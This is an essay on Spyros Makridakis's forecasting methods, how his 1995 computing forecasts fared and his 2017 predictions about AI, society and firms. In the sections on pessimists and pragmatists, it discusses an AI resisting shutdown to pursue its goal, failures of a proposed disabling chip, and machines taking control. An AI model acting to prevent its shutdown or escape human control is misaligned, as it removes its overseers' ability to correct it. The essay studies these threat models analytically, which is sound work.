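# Spyros Makridakis on the AI revolution and the limits of forecasting it

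## Who is Spyros Makridakis, and how does he forecast a technological revolution?

Spyros Makridakis (born 1941) is a Greek scholar of forecasting. He founded the M-competitions, public contests that compare forecasting methods on data not used to fit them. The first was reported in 1982. He has also spent decades forecasting how computers would affect society and business. In 1995 he predicted what computers and networks would change by 2015. In *The forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) revolution* (2017), he assessed those predictions and made new ones for 2037 about what he called the AI revolution, the period in which machines replace, supplement or amplify practically all mental tasks.

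Spyros Makridakis was on the Greek sailing team at the 1960 Olympics, according to *Spyros Makridakis*, a biography on the website of INSEAD, the French business school where he spent most of his career. According to his curriculum vitae, also titled *Spyros Makridakis* (Makridakis, 2025), he took a diploma in Piraeus in 1964 and a doctorate at New York University in 1969. He joined INSEAD in 1970 and held various posts there until 2008, when he became emeritus permanently. During those years he founded two journals, the *Journal of Forecasting* and the *International Journal of Forecasting*. He was rector of Neapolis University Pafos in Cyprus from 2014 to 2017, then moved to the University of Nicosia, where he founded a forecasting centre and became director of the Institute for the Future. He is now emeritus there too, according to the heading of his staff page, *Professor Emeritus Spyridon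 Makridakis*.

### Extending a trend

In *Forecasting*, an INSEAD working paper on planning and strategy, Makridakis (1995) proposed two ways to look decades ahead. Trend extrapolation means finding a pattern that has lasted a very long time and assuming it will continue. Forecasting by analogy means using the history of a similar earlier technology to predict how a new one will spread and what it will change.

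Makridakis bases his forecasts on trends that span centuries. After inflation, wheat and copper have become cheaper since about 1800 while wages have risen. He assumed that the real prices of standard goods would keep falling by 1% a year and that output per head would keep growing by 1.8%, both close to the averages for developed countries since 1800. At those rates, people's buying power doubles between 1990 and 2015 and reaches sixteen times its 1990 level by 2090. If prices fall by 2% a year instead of 1%, it reaches more than 45 times that level by 2090. Makridakis still thought such trends were fairly safe to extend, because they result from economic competition and should last about as long as it does.

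Makridakis distrusted shorter trends. In 1984 John Opel, the chairman of IBM, predicted that the company's sales would double from $50 billion to $100 billion by 1990. Extrapolating IBM's growth since 1954 gave $110 billion, so Opel could consider his forecast cautious. IBM hired more than 100,000 people because of such forecasts. In 1994 its sales were $64 billion, and it had lost over $13 billion in four years.

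IBM had drawn the wrong conclusion from thirty years of data. Makridakis used the price of copper, in constant 1994 dollars per kilo, to examine how many years would have been enough. He looked at the same price history over four periods, each contained within the next.

| Window | Apparent trend | R² | Forecast, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 months | falling | 0.974 | $1.42 in month 48 ($1.28 to $1.57) |
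| 14 years | flat | 0.007 | none given |
| 43 years (1932 to 1974) | rising | 0.743 | $5.66 ten years later ($4.12 to $7.80) |
| since 1800 | falling | 0.618 | $2.40 in 2005 ($1.37 to $4.22) |

R² measures how closely a fitted curve follows the data. It compares the curve's errors with the errors that remain if one simply guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the curve) ÷ (sum of squared errors around the average)

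An R² of 1 means that the curve passes through every point, and 0 means that it does no better than the average. The 28 months score highest by a wide margin. The falling curve fits them almost perfectly, and the forecast range is only 29 cents wide. But all 28 points come from a single decline within a 14-year period in which the price showed no overall rise or fall. R² measures only the errors inside the window, and the range is calculated from those same errors, so neither shows how well the curve fits prices outside it. As a result, the narrowest forecast range in the table comes from the shortest period of data.

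The flat window also shows why R² is a poor way to choose between trends. When prices have no trend, the best curve is nearly their average, so R² drops towards zero however steady the prices were, and a score of 0.007 is no evidence against "flat".

Makridakis remarked that most executives complain that their data go back no more than five or ten years. Even 43 years of data can mislead, because copper prices from 1932 to 1974 were in the rising part of a long wave. A firm that opened a billion-dollar mine because of that rise would have been in trouble, since by 1993 the price had fallen below even its long declining trend. Although two shorter windows fit better, Makridakis settled on the series since 1800 because the industrial revolution began to take effect at about that time, which is a historical judgement rather than a statistical one.

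He is less convincing on the swings around the trend. Makridakis held that they are random walks, running totals of chance events:

Yₜ = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ

Here each e is a random shock that averages zero. The best forecast of a random walk is its latest value, and nobody can foresee its turning points. As evidence, he generated ten such series and showed that the best match strikingly resembled copper's cycles. He took this as proof, but it shows only that chance can produce such a pattern. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his own forecast that copper would return to its trend, because a true random walk has no tendency to do so.

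### Borrowing the history of an earlier revolution

A new technology has no data series going back to 1800, so Makridakis used the industrial revolution as his model for computers. He had been making this comparison since at least 1989, when he used it in *Management in the 21st Century* to forecast what kinds of firms and managers would emerge. His 1995 working paper presents it as a table of paired milestones. The main ones are shown below.

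| Mechanical power | Computer power |
|---|---|
| 1712: Newcomen's steam engine | 1946: ENIAC, an early electronic computer |
| 1784: Watt's improved steam engine | 1950s: IBM's business computers |
| 1876: Otto's internal combustion engine | 1973: microprocessor |
| 1890: cars | 1977: Apple's computer |
| 1901: electricity in homes | 1980s: computers with modems |
| 1919: electricity in a third of homes | 1993: personal computers in a third of homes |
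| 1950s: electrical appliances in widespread use | "200?": computer communications in widespread use |
| 1960s: cars in widespread use | "200?": services and shopping at a distance |

The most important pair is the one for a third of homes, which puts computers in 1993 where electricity was in 1919, with the period of mass use still ahead. From this, Makridakis concluded that, if the analogy held, computers and networks should by 2015 have given firms as much extra productivity as the industrial revolution had given them by 1995.

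He gave no formula for the date, but a rough reconstruction comes close to it. It took 207 years to get from Newcomen's engine to electricity in a third of homes, and 47 to get from ENIAC to personal computers in a third of homes, so computers moved about 4.4 times as fast. At that speed, the 76 years from 1919 to 1995 shrink to about 17, and 17 years after 1993 is 2010. Without the speed-up, the same calculation gives 2069. The result therefore depends heavily on the pace, which he did not state in 1995. In 2017 Makridakis did describe it, writing that the gap between invention and widespread use keeps shrinking, from 200 years between Newcomen's engine and Ford's affordable car to ten between the first call from a handheld mobile phone and the phone's public launch.

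Makridakis also used the analogy to answer a complaint, common in the early 1990s, that heavy spending on computers had not made office workers more productive. Electricity, he replied, had needed more than 90 years to make a substantial difference to firms. Cars, after Ford, needed another half-century before they changed where people lived and shopped. Computers were only fifty years old, and people still used them mostly to do old tasks faster.

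All this rests on a single earlier revolution, and copper shows how badly even 43 observations can mislead. The best reply is in the working paper, where Makridakis broke the industrial revolution into five inventions and gave each a counterpart. He matched electricity with computer networks, which would carry computing power everywhere, and electrical appliances with the software that would run on them. He matched cars with working and shopping over a network, which would give people much of the same freedom without the journey. The telephone's counterpart was a link that carried pictures, data and several speakers at once, and television's was entertainment that viewers could choose for themselves. Five histories are better than one, and in all five the invention reached practically every household in most developed countries, though very few people in the early 1920s imagined it would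 spread so far.

Still, the five are hardly independent, since appliances and television needed electricity first. Worse, he chose them because they had succeeded. Makridakis himself warned against this in the same working paper, which opens with an attack on *In Search of Excellence*, the 1982 bestseller in which Tom Peters and Robert Waterman drew lessons from 36 outstanding American companies. He argued that studying past winners is a poor guide to who will win next. Ten years after the book appeared, a third of the 33 companies he could check were making losses or almost no profit.

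His five inventions are also all ones that succeeded. They can suggest how long a successful technology takes to spread, but they cannot show whether a given technology will succeed. This limitation mattered little for computers in 1995, when a third of homes had one and their success was hardly in doubt, but it is more serious for a younger technology.

### How forecasts of technology go wrong

Makridakis wanted the analogy to correct a habit as well as to supply a date. In his account, the errors people make about a technology change as it ages, in three phases:

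- Long before an invention exists, people often foresee it correctly but cannot say when it will come. In about 1260 Roger Bacon described ships that needed a single man to steer them, wagons that moved without animals, and flying machines.
- When the invention first appears, people underrate it. By Makridakis's account, the chairman of IBM thought in the early 1950s that the world would want at most 100 computers.
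- Once it starts to spread, its makers and admirers promise too much too soon. His examples were the forecasts that robots would do all repetitive tasks by the end of the twentieth century, and that computers would by 1995 speak natural languages and show artificial intelligence.

The scheme fits many cases in hindsight, but it is harder to use in advance because forecasters have to know which phase a technology is in. Sceptics and enthusiasts usually disagree about that, and both can appeal to the scheme. It also explains why Makridakis cared so much about timing. He thought that knowing when computers able to understand natural language would become cheap and common might matter more than knowing that they would exist.

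His later work focuses more on what nobody can predict. In 2009 he and Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and rare events, edited a special journal issue on planning under "low levels of predictability". In 2020 he published a review of forecasting in social settings with the forecasters Rob Hyndman and Fotios Petropoulos. Makridakis describes this research as a search for ways to decide well "given our inability to forecast accurately". His 1995 working paper had already given the reasons for this inability. New technology breaks old patterns, and people act on a forecast, sometimes in ways that make it false. Even a correct forecast may be of little use to people who all believe it. Everyone saw the boom in personal computers coming, so manufacturers expanded at the same time, and price wars bankrupted many of them.

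A prediction that AI will cause mass unemployment may lead governments to retrain workers or to tax and redistribute, and may then fail partly because people believed it. The sensible response is to give wide ranges and plan for being wrong. Makridakis did give a wide range in his copper forecast for 2005, with the top three times the bottom. His 2017 forecasts about AI include the word "probably" and dates that specify only the decade, such as "203?", but no such ranges.

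### How the 1995 forecasts came out

*The forthcoming information revolution. Its impact on society and firms*, which Makridakis published in the journal *Futures* in 1995, contains the forecasts he later assessed. He predicted that around 2015 the information revolution would be at about the stage the industrial revolution had reached in 1995. By then it would have changed how people shop, work, learn and entertain themselves, and firms would have flatter hierarchies and competitors all over the world.

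In 2017 Makridakis, who by then used the term "digital revolution", reviewed the article's predictions. He quoted its list of twelve things a single computer would be able to do, including video calls, shopping, banking, reservations, medical advice and news, and reported that all twelve had come true. He also credited himself with predicting wireless access from anywhere, the decline of large industrial firms and the falling share of workers in farming and manufacturing. He counted smartphones, search engines, social networks, free cloud storage and the scale of the Internet as misses. He concluded that he had predicted the general trend correctly but had undervalued the most important inventions.

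Much of that is fair, and few forecasters publish a list of their misses. But he was judging his own forecasts, and some of his judgments are not justified.

The twelve hits are the safest, but also the easiest. They concern what a computer *can* do, so a modest number of users would have made them true. Booking flights by computer was already routine in 1995, and Makridakis used it that year as an example of how networks had changed an industry.

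Makridakis's worst assessment of his own forecasts concerns automation. He counted as correct his claim that by 2015 there would be "little need for people to do repetitive manual or mental tasks". Ten pages later he cites estimates from the consultancy McKinsey that machines could take over 78% of predictable physical work, 69% of data processing and 64% of data collection. People were still doing this work in 2016, so the forecast had not come true.

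One could defend him by reading "little need" as a claim about what machines could do, whether or not employers had bought them. Even then, by McKinsey's figures, people would still be needed for roughly a fifth to a third of such work. In 1995 he had himself cited the promise that robots would do all repetitive work by 2000 as an example of overoptimism. His own forecast was similar, but it set the date fifteen years later and claimed slightly less than "all".

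Makridakis did not assess some of his other forecasts. The last row of the working paper's table predicted widespread use of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He had expected this since at least *Forecasting, Planning, and Strategies for the 21st Century* (1990). In the 2017 version of the table, that row reads "Collecting/Exploiting Big Data", with no comment on the change. He also changed the date for widespread remote shopping and services, which the working paper had tentatively placed in some year in the 2000s and which he checked against 2015 in the 2017 version.

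In the 2017 article, Makridakis lists his productivity forecast, which was the reason for the 2015 date in the working paper, among neither the hits nor the misses. Elsewhere in the article, he reports the economist Robert Gordon's argument that growth in developed countries has stalled for five decades and that technology has failed to revive it, along with the reply that the slowdown is temporary. If Gordon is right, the analogy failed on productivity, the measure Makridakis had chosen for it.

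Makridakis was too hard on himself when he wrote in 2017 that he had not foreseen the Internet "as such". He had named it in the abstract of his 1995 article as the kind of network through which people would buy goods from anywhere in the world. He did not foresee its size or the businesses that would grow on it.

After reviewing his 1995 forecasts, Makridakis warned in 2017 mainly against underestimating new technology. In 1995 he had warned managers about both the "overpessimism of disbelievers" and the overoptimism of a technology's proponents. He compared his own 1995 article to the 1828 claim by the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say that no machine would ever match even the worst horses at carrying people and goods through a crowded city. He also told readers not to extrapolate in a straight line, because they might underestimate what was coming. His list of misses supports that advice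 because it includes only developments he failed to foresee or underestimated. But the list omits repetitive work and expert systems, and when they are included, it shows that he erred in both directions.

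## What did he predict AI would mean for humanity?

In 2017 Makridakis, who advised against underestimating new technology, wrote that AI would probably have a greater impact over the next twenty years than the industrial and digital revolutions combined. He also wrote that in the same period computers and robots would probably "achieve, or come close to, human intelligence" and become serious competitors for every job that people do.

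### Human-level machines in the 2030s

Makridakis dated these changes in a third column that he added to his table of milestones. The column starts in 1990 with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, reading handwritten digits. It also includes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016. He forecast that computer translation, self-driving cars and "deep neural learning" would be in widespread use in the 2020s, and the column ends with the forecast "203? Machines reach human intelligence".

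He did not explain how he chose that decade, but he may have extrapolated from his table, which puts AlphaGo in the same row as the years when a third of homes had electricity (1919) and personal computers (1993). He judged that the digital revolution had arrived on schedule in 2015, 22 years after 1993. Adding 22 years to AlphaGo's 2016 victory gives 2038. If this was his reasoning, it is flawed because the share of homes measures how far a technology has spread, whereas AlphaGo's victory shows only what one program could do. The history of electricity may suggest how long people take to adopt an existing technology, but it is little help in predicting when someone will invent a new one.

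The forecast is also hard to score because Makridakis never defined human intelligence. He wrote "come close to" it in his text but "reach" it in his table, which is a harder standard to meet. A generous judge could say that machines have already come close.

### Four views of what would follow

Makridakis asked what role people would have once machines could do practically all their tasks as well or better, and much more cheaply. He sorted the answers into those of optimists, pessimists, pragmatists and doubters.

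The main optimist Makridakis discusses is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicted in 2005 that computers would match human intelligence around 2029. Kurzweil expected a "Singularity" by 2045, after which people and machines would no longer be clearly distinct. He predicted that genetics would slow or even reverse ageing, and that nanotechnology would turn information and cheap materials into almost any product. Robots would do the work, so people would work only when they wanted to, at jobs that interested them.

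Makridakis gave three reasons why optimists saw no limit to deep learning, the use of large neural networks. Researchers could build on each other's open-source software, programs would apply what they had learned from one task to another, and programs would eventually write better programs. The third prediction has held up well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But Kurzweil's utopia also depends on someone reversing ageing and on the owners of the robots sharing the wealth. Faster software development is only weak evidence for the first and no evidence for the second.

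The pessimists Makridakis described worry mostly that people will gradually give up control to machines. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions would turn out better, until people depended on them and were afraid to choose for themselves. Makridakis illustrated the process with driving. Self-driving cars cause fewer accidents because alcohol, fatigue and texting don't impair their driving, so governments may one day forbid people to drive. He thought such a ban would amount to admitting that computers are superior, and that afterwards "there will be no limits" to what people would hand over, including nuclear plants, public policy and economic strategy. He saw some merit in letting computers choose presidents, since voters often regret their choices, but he did not expect anyone to accept the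 idea soon.

Makridakis was more certain of the first step, a law against human driving, in his manuscript than in the published article. He first wrote that the law "will" come, then changed this to "may" and added that it may only restrict human driving and could be some time away.

The later steps are harder to defend. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, so it is easy to judge how well a computer drives. But people disagree about what an economic policy should achieve, and a more accurate computer cannot settle that. Makridakis cited computers' "objectivity" as their biggest advantage, but objectivity helps only after somebody has chosen the goal. Still, Joy's argument does not require anyone to formally admit that computers are superior, because people could gradually come to depend on computers through many small conveniences, without passing a law.

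Makridakis also counted the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the pessimists. Harari asked whether organisms are just algorithms, whether intelligence is worth more than consciousness, and what will happen when algorithms without consciousness know people better than they know themselves. Makridakis thought Harari had already answered these questions by writing that science was converging on a "dogma" that life is data processing. But calling a belief a dogma is hardly endorsing it. Makridakis also acknowledged that Harari admitted nobody knows how the technology will develop.

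The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears in the same group, but Makridakis left out his main argument. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), described it as the danger of deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its goals. Such a system may pursue those goals in ways that people did not predict and cannot reverse. Specifying the wrong goal once in a powerful enough machine would be enough for things to go wrong, even if people had not grown lazy or dependent.

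### The view he rejected

Makridakis rejected outright only the doubters, represented mainly by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus argued in 1972 that formal rules could not capture human expertise. He also pointed to failed predictions by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Simon said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty.

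Makridakis replied that both predictions had only been late, but he understated the delays, which makes early AI forecasters look better than they were. Simon's deadline for chess was 1968 and Deep Blue won in 1997, a delay of 29 years, not the 21 that Makridakis gives. The deadline for machines to do all human work was 1985. Makridakis attributed this prediction to Daniel Crevier, the historian who reported it, and wrote that it would miss "by about a decade". It was already 32 years late by then, and will be at least 45 years late if machines reach human intelligence in the 2030s.

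Makridakis's conclusion about Dreyfus is still largely right, though for a reason he did not spell out. Deep Blue relied on rules and enormous speed, as Makridakis explained, but AlphaGo won by learning. David Silver, one of its developers, described its knowledge of Go as implicit. Dreyfus may therefore have been right that rules would not capture expertise, but wrong to think that this ruled out capable machines.

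Some subtler doubters held that computers could never be creative, but recent results in mathematics seriously challenge that view. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important problems by October.

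### The view he leaned towards

The pragmatists believed that people could keep AI under control. Makridakis named Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the physicist Michio Kaku, who trusted in OpenAI and effective regulation. He also named the journalist John Markoff, who distinguished between building machines that duplicate human intelligence and intelligence augmentation, which uses computers to strengthen human judgment instead of replacing it. Pragmatists claimed that if researchers concentrated on augmentation, people could stay ahead of AI, or at least not fall behind. As a last resort, manufacturers could put a chip in every thinking machine to disable it in an emergency.

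Makridakis leaned toward their view without formally joining them. He wrote that machines would eventually be at least as smart as people and would seriously compete with them "if left unchecked" and if people failed to use AI fully to augment their own abilities. He left open whether the result would be a utopia, a dystopia or something in between.

As evidence for augmentation, Makridakis wrote that the world chess champion was now neither a human nor a computer but humans using laptops. He credited this example to the pragmatists in his discussion and to the optimists in his conclusions. It was not literally true, since Magnus Carlsen, the world champion in 2017, played without a computer. Makridakis was referring to "freestyle" chess, in which players may consult one. Teams of humans and computers did very well in freestyle chess for a time, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers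 won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers.

Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one will usually make the move worse. Correspondence chess, where the international rules allow players to use programs, is the closest thing to a permanent test of whether people still help. Almost every game at the top level now ends in a draw, which gives little sign that the human partner adds much. This is weaker evidence than a long match between mixed teams and programs playing alone, because we can't tell from a draw who chose the moves. The pragmatists' view requires augmentation to last indefinitely, but in chess it seems to have been a stage that lasted some years.

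The advantage of combining people with computers may last longer in other fields than in chess. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Makridakis doubted whether AlphaGo's skill would carry over to situations in which the rules change. In medicine, a doctor and a patient have to decide what they want from a treatment before anyone can calculate the best one. This is a reason to keep people involved, but it differs from the argument based on chess, which was that people and computers play better together than computers do alone.

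The disabling chip is less convincing. Every machine would need one, and somebody would have to notice the danger in time and be willing to use the chip. If Joy is right, people will by then depend on the machines too much to switch them off. A capable machine may also have reason to prevent a shutdown, if Bostrom is right, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off.

Makridakis later returned to augmentation with Antonis Polemitis, a colleague at the University of Nicosia. The two had been debating whether AI was approaching human intelligence or was closer to a hedgehog's. In their chapter *Human Intelligence (HI) Versus Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Intelligence Augmentation (IA)* (2023), they concluded that human and artificial intelligence are different in nature and complement each other. They again set out four scenarios and discussed how AI, nanotechnology and neuroscience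 might together improve human intelligence substantially, which brings the pragmatists' method close to Kurzweil's hopes.

The chapter also makes the 2017 date harder to interpret. If human and machine intelligence differ in kind, machines may far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others for a long time, and there may be no particular year in which they reach the human level. Makridakis had predicted in 2017 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, was a decade away, but he and Polemitis later noted that leading experts disagreed about whether it was feasible at all.

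Markoff has also become less reassuring. In *Two computer scientists, two visions* (Markoff, 2024), he still distinguished between expanding the human mind and replacing it, but suggested that AI might threaten what it means to be human. This view is closer to Harari's than to his own confident pragmatism of 2017.

### What experts expected

Makridakis supported his timing with three surveys. The earliest asked people at a conference on AGI when it would be "effectively implemented", leaving the definition to them. Of the 60 who answered, 43.3% chose a date before 2030, 25% chose 2030 to 2049, 20% chose 2050 to 2099, 10% chose after 2100 and 1.7% said never. Asked whether AGI would be good for humanity, 85% said yes.

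Makridakis dated this survey to 2009, but Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that it followed the 2011 AGI conference. The organisers emailed the questions to conference participants, of whom more than 200 had registered, and several respondents complained about the choice of answers. People who attend an AGI conference are also more likely than most researchers to think AGI is coming.

Müller and Bostrom (2025) surveyed a broader group for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a study from 2012 and 2013 that they reposted in 2025. They asked hundreds of experts when "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Makridakis wrote that the two surveys were not far from Kurzweil's dates, and noted that Kurzweil might have influenced them. But the 50% date of 2040 is eleven years after Kurzweil's 2029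 and later than the decade Makridakis himself predicted.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, ran the third survey in March 2016. He asked when "superintelligence" would arrive, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of the 193 fellows of the main American AI association who were asked replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive. Makridakis rightly pointed out that superintelligence is a harder standard than human-level AI, so a later date is natural.

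Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity, and Makridakis repeated this view in his conclusions. Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had asked experts only about dates, not about a threat, and had then treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. They argued that climate change shows why a distant catastrophe can still deserve attention. Bostrom had asked about harm in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

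Etzioni replied that claims about risk should rest on data and that his article had offered some. He apologised for quoting a personal attack on Bostrom but did not answer the main objection, which seems decisive to me.

Newer forecasts fall on both sides of Makridakis's date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, the end of Makridakis's decade. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction,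 gave a median of 2047.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. An impact greater than the industrial and digital revolutions combined would presumably need one of these two levels, so the ratings imply about a one-in-three chance of something like Makridakis's central forecast.

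There is good reason to think that such panels underestimate how fast AI capabilities improve. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, was a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment yet. These results make Makridakis's date for human-level machines more plausible, but not his forecast of their impact.

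Some forecasters now think the 2030s are too late. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI researchers cannot easily collect, and METR's report does not address that. This is a strong objection to the 2027 date, but it is compatible with Makridakis's later one.

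### Was there plenty of time?

Makridakis wrote that the dangers of AI were "well understood" and that there was "plenty of time" to debate them and act wisely. He observed that catastrophes appeal to scientists who want publicity and journalists who want good stories. Although the probability of disaster might be extremely small, he argued that nobody should ignore it because the damage could be so great. Since "progress cannot be halted", he thought the only rational course was to identify the risks and find ways to avoid them.

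By Makridakis's own dates, "plenty of time" meant 13 to 22 years. People can also understand a danger for decades without knowing how to prevent it. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener clearly described the problem of giving a machine the wrong goal, and that it was still unsolved in 2016. But Makridakis recognised that prevention would be hard, and ended his article by quoting the writer Daniel Faggella, who called global cooperation on safeguards the hardest task of all.

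Makridakis gave no argument for the claim that progress cannot be halted, and many people who work on AI now want to slow it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause and warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months.

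Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, however, reported that a University College London survey suggested they were not. Researchers may still want slower progress for reasons other than the risk of human extinction. Their support for a pause also doesn't show that governments and competing companies could agree on one.

Even if nobody can stop AI, companies could develop it more slowly, so managing the consequences is not the only option left. Lifland and colleagues preferred a pause, but would also accept substantially slower work on the most advanced systems. Makridakis did not discuss slowing AI development, although the regulation the pragmatists wanted could have that effect.

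### Four labels for three questions

Each of the four scenarios combines separate predictions about how capable AI will become, how well things will turn out, and whether people will stay in control.

| View | Capability | Outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | human level by 2029, far beyond it by 2045 | abundance and longer lives | people partly merge with machines |
| Pessimists | smarter than people | people become second-rate, or worse | machines decide |
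| Pragmatists | powerful, but people can keep up | good if people prepare | regulation, augmentation and a disabling chip |
| Doubters | never equal to people | no threat | no special problem |

Real people often combine the answers differently. Makridakis called Bostrom a pessimist, but Dafoe and Russell quoted Bostrom's prediction that success in controlling AI would lead to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". Bostrom agrees with Kurzweil about how much AI could do and how good the result could be, but they disagree about how hard AI is to control. Makridakis shares the optimists' view of what AI can do and the pragmatists' view of how to control it, and has no settled view of the outcome.

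The four labels don't cover every possible view, even on how capable AI could become. Tadepalli finds it plausible that AI could become superhuman at AI research and still be held back on less clearly defined tasks. Such AI would be far more capable than the doubters expect, but not capable enough to bring about Kurzweil's Singularity.

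## What did he predict for firms and jobs, and how do the predictions stand?

Makridakis expected AI to change firms and employment at least as much as the industrial revolution had. He thought the changes would be much harder to predict, because they depend on how quickly AI takes over non-repetitive mental work and on how much faster technology advances once programs write other programs. He began by looking for what the most successful firms of 2016 had in common.

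### Four digital firms and four traditional ones

In December 2016 Makridakis compared Apple, Google, Amazon and Facebook with Walmart, Toyota, the health-care company Johnson & Johnson and the investment group Berkshire Hathaway. The digital firms had about 15% as many employees as the traditional ones, but their shares were worth 67% more in total. He gave three main reasons: digital technology had made the digital firms' workers more productive, the firms kept improving their products, and investors expected their revenues to grow quickly.

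One of his figures is wrong. He put Johnson & Johnson's revenue at $15.4 billion and concluded that Facebook earned more than ten times as much revenue per employee. But Johnson & Johnson's *2015 Annual Report* gives sales of $70.1 billion and a profit of $15.4 billion, so he evidently copied the profit by mistake. With about 127,100 employees, the company's revenue per employee was:

$70.07 billion ÷ 127,100 ≈ $0.55 million

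Facebook's was $1.15 million, about twice as much. The table below includes the correction and ranks the firms by revenue per employee.

| Firm | Employees (thousands) | Market value ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per employee ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 115 | 617.5 | 233.7 | 2.03 |
| Google | 57 | 560.8 | 74.5 | 1.31 |
| Facebook | 16 | 347.2 | 18 | 1.15 |
| Toyota | 346 | 200.7 | 237 | 0.68 |
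| Berkshire Hathaway | 331 | 407.2 | 210.8 | 0.64 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 127 | 308.9 | 70.1 | 0.55 |
| Amazon | 270 | 365.9 | 107 | 0.40 |
| Walmart | 2,200 | 214.6 | 482 | 0.22 |

Amazon ranks below three of the four traditional firms. Walmart also distorts the totals, because it employs 2.2 million of the 3 million people in the traditional group. Without it, the digital firms have 57%, instead of 15%, as many employees as the traditional ones.

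The fairest comparison is between the two retailers. Makridakis pointed out that Walmart had more than eight times Amazon's staff but only 4.5 times its revenue. Still, revenue per employee is a rough measure of productivity. Amazon's revenue includes its cloud-computing business, and Apple's employee count leaves out the people who assemble its phones, because they work for other companies.

### What the winners had in common

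Makridakis drew four success factors from the digital firms:

- They were extremely innovative. He thought breakthroughs were hard to recognise in advance, and noted that Google's founders could not sell their search engine for $1.6 million in the late 1990s.
- They used technology well, especially the Internet, to sell products and run their operations.
- They attracted talented people with high salaries, stock options and pleasant workplaces. He expected talent to matter more as machines took over the easier tasks.
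- They bought other companies, more than 400 between them. Facebook paid $19 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp, which had 55 employees.

He claimed that nobody would be able to automate any of the four for at least twenty years. All of them depend on human judgement about an uncertain future, and he thought only people could notice when conditions had changed so much that an algorithm no longer worked.

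But he found these factors by studying winners, which is what he had criticised *In Search of Excellence* for doing. Yahoo also hired talented engineers, built its business on the Internet and bought many start-ups, yet in 2016 it agreed to sell its main business for less than $5 billion. Makridakis admitted that nobody in 1995 could have predicted the success of the four firms. Google and Facebook did not exist, Amazon was a year old, and Apple was about to lose almost $2 billion over the next two years.

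The claim about automation also conflicts with his own timeline, in which machines reach human intelligence in the 2030s and compete for every job, including those of managers. The two forecasts are consistent only if such machines arrive at the very end of the decade, or if "human intelligence" excludes business judgement. In 2018 he even described companies with no managers or employees that would run entirely on computer code.

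### When every firm has the same algorithm

Makridakis had another reason to think that people would still make the difference between firms. His argument has four steps:

1. A firm develops an algorithm that predicts exactly what customers want.
2. If the firm keeps it secret, competitors eventually work out how to copy it. If it is for sale, they buy it quickly.
3. Firms without the algorithm probably go out of business.
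4. All the surviving firms have it, so it gives none of them an advantage. It has become a competitive requirement.

Suppose an algorithm saves a shop $1 on a product that sells for $10. The first shop to use it earns an extra dollar on each sale. Once every shop has it, competition pushes the price towards $9, and the saving goes to customers.

The second step is the weakest. Makridakis assumed that practically everyone had access to both the data and the techniques for analysing them. The techniques are often available, but only Google has the records of what its users search for and click on. He also acknowledged that dominant firms could buy up future competitors and create a "winner takes all" environment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that advantages soon disappear.

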